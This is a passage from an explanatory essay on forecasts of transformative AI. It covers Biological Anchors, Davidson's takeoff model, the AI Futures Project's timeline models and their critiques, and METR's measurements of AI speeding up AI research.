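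Moore's and Wright's laws also forecast only the cost of things that people can already make. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by more than half per year on average. A forecaster could have extended that trend to estimate when sequencing a genome would cost $1,000, but not when sequencing would lead to its first cure, because that also depended on what biologists would find in the genomes. Forecasters who extend trends in AI ability face a similar limit.

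## The Biological Anchors forecast of transformative AI, 2020

Biological Anchors is a model of when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released it as a draft in September 2020. She counted a system as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

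Cost trends can show how much computation a billion dollars will buy in 2040, but not how much a transformative AI system needs. Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, since evolution has already produced one general intelligence. Her model then projects how much computation developers can afford each year. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the requirement is below what developers can afford that year.

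Earlier forecasters compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives some of their predictions for when human-level AI would arrive. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted it by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra instead asked how much computation it takes to train a brain, which is far more than it takes to run one for a second.

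### Six comparisons with biology

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists Cotra's estimates of what a transformative system would need with the algorithms of 2020, and the weight she gave each one:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
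|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
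| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, with the brainpower of a nematode worm on average. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a transformative system would need no more computation than AlphaStar, a program that plays a video game.

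The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. They multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the system does per second of human-speed experience, which Cotra set near the brain's. N is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. That takes almost no time for a program that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered values of H from one second to a billion seconds and called H the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

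### What developers can afford

The second half of the model projects effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for the same result, effective compute doubles even without new chips.

Cotra projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a million-fold fall. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, up to a cap that differed between anchors. Together, the three trends would increase the effective computation of the largest training run about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

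The resulting distribution gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, wrote that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### What the audit found

The forecast date can't be checked yet, but the forecast's inputs can be compared with six years of data. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using figures John Crox collected for *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) from the research group Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year.

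Biological Anchors was close on spending and the price of computation, so it roughly predicted the boom in data centers. It did not account for developers training each model for longer. Its largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% it forecast. On these figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and what happened (measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply).

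The middle of her requirement distribution is near 10³⁵ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. The formula from the example of 1,000-fold growth gives the wait:

| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's post-2025 rates | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Forecast, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
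| Measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The first row matches Cotra's published median better than the second. Crox also gives a forecast of about 2.5x for a later model with similar assumptions, and a measured rate of about 12x. The audit may therefore understate the error.

The last row assumes that growth of 10.7x a year continues for all 12 years. Crox expects physical computation to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centers for its next model.

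### Where the 30% came from

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They rebuilt six photo-labelling programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation required therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

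She then lowered the rate from 68% to about 30%, for two reasons. Image labeling has a clear score that many researchers compete to improve, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate further from the true rate, which was around 200%.

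Using the study's own rate changes the forecast in the table to about 4.7x a year and shortens the wait from 22 years to 18. A reader suggested to Astral Codex Ten that the forecast was too late because Cotra had rounded down. Alexander replied that it would still have been far too late if she had rounded up, and the arithmetic broadly supports him. Most of the error came from using AlexNet's performance as the target, which was an easy one by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

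Cotra identified algorithmic progress as the model's weak point, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

### How the objections have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers need, because engineers have insights and evolution doesn't. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander's illustration is that nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and that no measure of gradual improvement would have captured the change.

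Alexander judges that no such break had occurred by February 2026. He counts the models introduced in 2024, which do more computation before they answer, as a real change but a small one on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's conclusion about timing has held up better than his prediction of a new approach. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first, so the date should be earlier either way.

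The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since steady growth eventually reaches any threshold. Alexander answered that the model is still useful because it calculates when the threshold is reached. Nostalgebraist made what turned out to be the more important criticism almost in passing, which was that the algorithm forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

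Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and for how fast prices fall. He thought both should be probability distributions that change over time.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the model but still defended it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the model is valuable for setting limits on the date of transformative AI. Someone who distrusts comparisons with the brain may still doubt that engineers will need more computation than all of evolution used. The date when developers can afford that much computation is then a rough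 upper bound.

The defense of the model as an upper bound still holds after the audit, because faster growth only brings that bound closer. The evolution anchor requires 18 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. If such growth could last, reaching it would take about 32 years at 3.6x a year, or 17 or 18 years at 10.7x. But an upper bound doesn't help someone who needs to know how soon AI might arrive. Cotra also published a median that matched her own beliefs, so it is fair to judge the model as a forecast too.

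### Models that let AI speed up its own development

Biological Anchors assumes that only people do AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor for Open Philanthropy in which AI systems gradually take over that work. The successor forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

In each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. That share raises the output of researchers and the whole economy, which produces better algorithms, better chips and more money for the next step. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. With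 his best-guess inputs, crossing that gap takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help and about five if it does.

Sources give different dates for the original forecast of Davidson's model because it produced several. When Davidson sampled the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times, the median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Biological Anchors. A single run with his best guesses gave 2044. The date moved about five years earlier if developers could make up for less training by letting a system run for longer. That adjustment is probably the source of the 2040 date that Crox and the AI Futures Project quote.

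Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

Crox first updated the model with Epoch's growth figures, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Second, he cut the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He based this on the size of existing systems and his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He also used Davidson's model, in which AI that can do everything needs about a million times as much effective compute as AI that can do 1% of tasks. The two changes together gave a date of late 2028, and his three scenarios average about 2030.

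Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but about half of that change comes from the lower requirement. The 2.5% is much harder to check than the growth figures. Crox himself considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and says the number is hard to ground in data.

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also takes its compute requirement from the biological anchors and lets AI speed up research. Greenblatt writes in *GATE review* that it better models how companies would earn money from automation and invest it in new chip factories. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs, and that the updated Davidson model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The two models share so many assumptions that their agreement is weak evidence.

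### A wrong number or a wrong equation?

Most of the known error in Biological Anchors looks like parameter error. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date in the table from 2042 to 2033. In contrast, changing the growth rate could not fix the model in the growth example at the start, because that model had no way for growth to stop.

However, there may be no single correct rate of algorithmic progress to use in the forecast. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT research group FutureTech, finds that some of the most important improvements save much more computation in large models than in small ones. Measured progress also depends on which older algorithm researchers use as a baseline. The same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another.

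If that is right, treating algorithms as a multiplier that grows at a fixed rate is a structural error, and raising the rate from 30% to 200% only hides it. The 200% figure comes from years when developers were rapidly building larger models. If they stop, algorithmic progress may slow too, and a forecast that treats the two as separate will predict transformative AI too early.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts gains from better training data as "algorithmic progress". A study of programs that all learned from the same collection of photographs couldn't have measured those gains.

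The forecast leaves out the effect of AI on AI research, which is a clearer structural error. Davidson estimated that this omission accounts for about six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's. But it can't explain why effective compute grew so fast from 2020 to 2025, because AI had barely begun to speed up research by then.

A comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that the framework assumes very little, because users can adjust it for almost anything. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. This flexibility is useful, but users can only adjust for problems they have thought of.

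It is also too early to say that the anchors were right. Alexander thinks they held up well, partly because the corrected model gives dates close to what forecasters now expect, but those expectations are forecasts too. Developers have measured the growth of effective compute, but nobody will know how much transformative AI requires until someone builds it. Crox's estimate of the requirement for AGI is several thousand times lower than the one Davidson had used.

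### Why the sensitivity analysis didn't warn readers enough

Cotra tested how much her forecast depended on its assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes her estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative assumptions, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. Users could also change the inputs. When she released the draft, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share its main graphs widely.

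A reader who took the 45% seriously would have been well prepared for what followed. But three totals don't show which input matters most, and the report emphasized the horizon length. That was reasonable, since the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which takes nine years to cover at growth of 3.6x a year. The tripling of the growth rate turned out to matter about as much as the horizon length.

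The main forecast also understated the uncertainty, even though its 80% interval ran from 2031 to some time after 2100. Nearly all of that width came from uncertainty about the compute requirement. The growth rates were fixed, as Hobbhahn pointed out, so the interval barely allowed for errors in them.

Using distributions in place of single values would still have missed the true rate of algorithmic progress, even if they had covered the whole published range. Cotra knew of estimates for other kinds of software in which the computation needed halved every 13 to 36 months. The true rate, 200% a year, halves it about every seven and a half months. Even the fastest published rate would have shortened the 22-year wait only to about 17 years. To include the true rate, Cotra would have had to allow for rates faster than any in the studies she used, on the grounds that none of them had measured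 the most advanced AI systems.

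## The AI Futures Project's timeline models, 2025 to 2026

Biological Anchors relied on an estimate of how much computation a transformative system needs, and nobody could check that estimate. In 2025 the AI Futures Project started instead from the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, which researchers can measure. The group has since revised its model and dates several times and published its reasons, so outsiders can see which assumptions changed the forecast.

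### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To measure it, METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours.

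AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls with length. In simplified form it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β)

L is how long the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and β (beta) sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and H is four hours, then for a one-hour task L/H is 0.25 and the system's chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

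METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and much real work isn't like that, so a system with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily take over an hour of anybody's job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

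METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's later data, puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or about 6.4 years at the old rate and 3.2 at the new one.

### The curve behind "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario of how AI might become superhuman during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, helped build a model to support the scenario. The model forecast when AI would match the best human programmers while working faster and more cheaply.

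The model used two methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length such a programmer would need. The other estimated when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the skills those tasks leave out, such as working in large codebases without clear feedback.

If the time horizon grows exponentially, every doubling takes equally long. The forecasters thought later doublings might come faster, because going from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also reasoned that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. In some of their simulations, each doubling therefore took 10% less time than the one before.

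Call the length of the first doubling T0 and the fraction saved each time α (alpha). The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. The first n of them take this long altogether:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon, gives:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T0/α and the base approaches zero. With T0 at 4.5 months, the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months.

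H0 doesn't affect that date. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a working month of 167 hours from different starting points:

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 114 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 203 months | just under 45 months |

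On the faster curve, even an AI system that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work today would be able to do a month of human work less than four years from now.

The title of "AI 2027" suggested more confidence in that date than its writers had. Scott Alexander, one of them, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved to 2028. Other team members' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

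In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because AI might arrive decades from now but can't arrive before today.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the model fixed α at 10% in every simulation that used the faster curve. Nobody had measured α, but it largely determined the result. With T0 at 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months if α is 5% and in 30 months if α is 15%.

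Titotal also objected that the model treated the starting horizon as exactly known, although METR's measurements have wide error bars. Adding that uncertainty would barely have changed the dates. On the faster curve, doubling the starting horizon from 15 to 30 minutes brings a month-long horizon only about two months closer. The forecast therefore hardly depends on the main measurement behind it, which is a worse problem than the missing error bars.

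The third objection was that many curves fit the data. METR had measured only about a dozen leading models, and titotal drew several curves that passed close to the data points. Some reached superhuman programming within a few years, while others leveled off first.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. He and his colleagues also conceded that a graph they had shared publicly showed a curve the model hadn't produced. But they defended the faster curve, arguing that a dozen data points can't determine its shape and that forecasters have to choose one on other grounds. Their reason for expecting an unlimited horizon supports a curve that reaches infinity at some point, but it doesn't favor 10% over 5%, so it does little to narrow down the date.

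The blogger Dynomight drew a different lesson from the dispute, arguing that if judgment decides the shape of the curve, forecasters may as well draw it by hand. They can print METR's graph, sketch many plausible continuations and count how many cross the threshold by each year. A hand-drawn line can speed up, flatten or bend twice, whereas a formula can produce only certain shapes. Readers can also see at once that the line is somebody's opinion.

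This fairly describes how much the data could support. But titotal could not have shown that the curve reached infinity after 45 months if the forecasters hadn't written it down, and nobody can analyze a sketch in the same way. Researchers also can't hindcast fairly with their own sketches, since they already know how the line continued.

An equation can at least be tested on data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This is evidence against a single steady trend, though the acceleration may have been a one-time jump.

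### The rebuilt model of December 2025

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the curve with a simulation of AI research. In the new model, AI systems help write code, which lets a company run more experiments. They also gradually get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. More and better experiments produce better algorithms, which make AI more capable, a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's model. Each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last, so the loop can speed up or slow down depending on the model's inputs.

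Time horizons still mattered because the group used them to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation would need. It defined full coding automation as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The rebuilt model put that point three to five years later than the April model had. The group attributed the change more to its modeling than to new evidence, though someone who followed only the dates might have thought that AI progress had disappointed the group. The new model predicted less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and it accounted for slower growth in computation and research staff.

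The model's median with Lifland's inputs was late 2030, but he gave 2032 as his own, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for training data shortages, which the model did not include. He assumed that the omissions would, on balance, cause delay.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

Unlike most forecasts of advanced AI, "AI 2027" made dozens of smaller predictions that readers could check before the final date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with what had happened by the end of 2025. For each one, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

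Overall, progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project revised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. The result depends on how the project combines the predictions. Averaging by category, the method it preferred, gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

Progress was especially slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

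The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph. Readers could therefore judge the forecast a success or a failure from the same measurement, depending on which curve they had seen.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if the 65% pace continued, the scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid 2029 instead of happening within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, they expected it to run from mid 2028 to mid 2030.

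They graded their own work, although they published every prediction and result. The grades also mostly test the part of the scenario before AI speeds up AI research, and the later dates depend heavily on that speed-up. Progress was behind the scenario on how much AI helps software research, the one measure that tests the speed-up directly.

### Shorter dates in April and August 2026

The group's forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that time horizons had kept growing with new models at the fast pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought full coding automation would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

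| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the one above it, so the final revision was larger than the difference between the two dates.

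By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method has "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to full coding automation. People also disagreed strongly about how much faster each doubling should be than the last, which could change the forecast enormously. Titotal had raised a closely related problem 14 months earlier.

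They therefore added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute full coding automation needs, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They preferred the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so a simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

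Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

Unlike the 2025 curve, this one depends heavily on its starting value. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, surveyed its staff, whose answers averaged an uplift of 4. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 with everything else unchanged moves the date from May 2028 to the spring of 2030. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the survey figures suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, moves it to November 2027.

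The three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. However, all three fed into the same simulation of AI research, so the dates could be similar and still share its errors.

Kokotajlo and Lifland differed much more in their stated confidence than in their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for full coding automation ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They used the same model, but Lifland thought progress was far more likely to stall.

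### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR published the findings on November 5, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

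METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

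The figure fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

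### A result the model gave less than 4%

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This fits METR's central figures, since 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase, or about 1.7-fold. They reported that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

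The miss doesn't prove the model wrong, because the result still had a 4% chance under it. How much a forecaster should lower her trust in the model depends on the alternatives. Suppose she had put 90% on the model and 10% on the possibility that it seriously underestimated AI's help with research, in which case a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 40% chance. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the result under that explanation gives 0.036 for the model and 0.040 for the alternative, so her trust in the model falls to about 47%.

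That calculation assumes that the 1.7 is correct. If the figure for all developers is correct instead, AI's share of the speed-up is only about 1.3-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The lower estimate would be at the top of his range.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's central estimate seriously and moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform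 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to get these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with software research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
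| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |

The first method discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate of 1.7 and takes the date from the rest. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the estimate for the wrong reason. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a strong claim that the forecasters could check separately.

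The forecast date also depends on how quickly the speed-up appeared. Keeping only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in those runs than in most others. Nearly all the methods rely on data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

### Why the forecasters missed the speed-up

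Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameters and the structure of their model. They call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One leading explanation concerns the stage just before full coding automation. They also found that each extra point on the capability index must recently have increased research speed more than earlier points did.

The December model gave later dates largely because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which was the main reason they graded that part of "AI 2027" as behind schedule. By November, METR's figures put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Expecting less help from AI had looked like the most justified correction in February, but it moved the model away from what METR found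 in the autumn.

This could be parameter error, if AI's help grows faster than they assumed, or structural error, if it depends on something missing from the model. One measurement from one company isn't enough to tell which.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help individual researchers to produce such a speed-up. She now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms normally contribute half the growth, they must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

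Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra experiments, it then takes four to nine times as much labor to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra estimates that labor would need to be sped up about 10-fold by now. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12-fold.

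### The evidence against a large speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a 10-fold speed-up is implausible. METR ruled out extra training computation as the main cause but didn't rule out extra computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental computation would by itself speed up overall progress 1.24-fold.

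Tadepalli also checks whether the staff's reports have plausible implications. By his calculation, if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labor speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect of AI is probably larger, as he also suspects.

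Google DeepMind had studied its own progress a month before METR published, and included the results in the safety report for a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organizational investment.

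Both findings could be right. Anthropic may have had stronger internal models or used them more, and the two companies measured progress with different indexes. Google DeepMind's position has also shifted. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on November 29 that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

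Tadepalli points out that Google's newest models perform well. He argues that if AI's help with research now decided which company leads, a company with weaker internal models shouldn't have caught up. But the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher requires only one company to build one, so slower progress at Google wouldn't refute it if METR is right about Anthropic.

His other objection concerns the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. METR studied how fast AI is getting better at AI research, which provides little evidence about how quickly that step would follow. AI with such broad expertise may need data from medicine, business or factories that no amount of AI research can produce. The AI Futures Project models this step as more of the same kind of progress.

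Some people who take METR's findings seriously still give later dates than the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If there is no deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

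## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Most people who forecast AI give only a number, without equations like the AI Futures Project's. Researchers collect these numbers in surveys and tournaments and average them, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. How an answer changes when the question is changed is a good clue to the unwritten model behind it.

### The same researchers, dates decades apart

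*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

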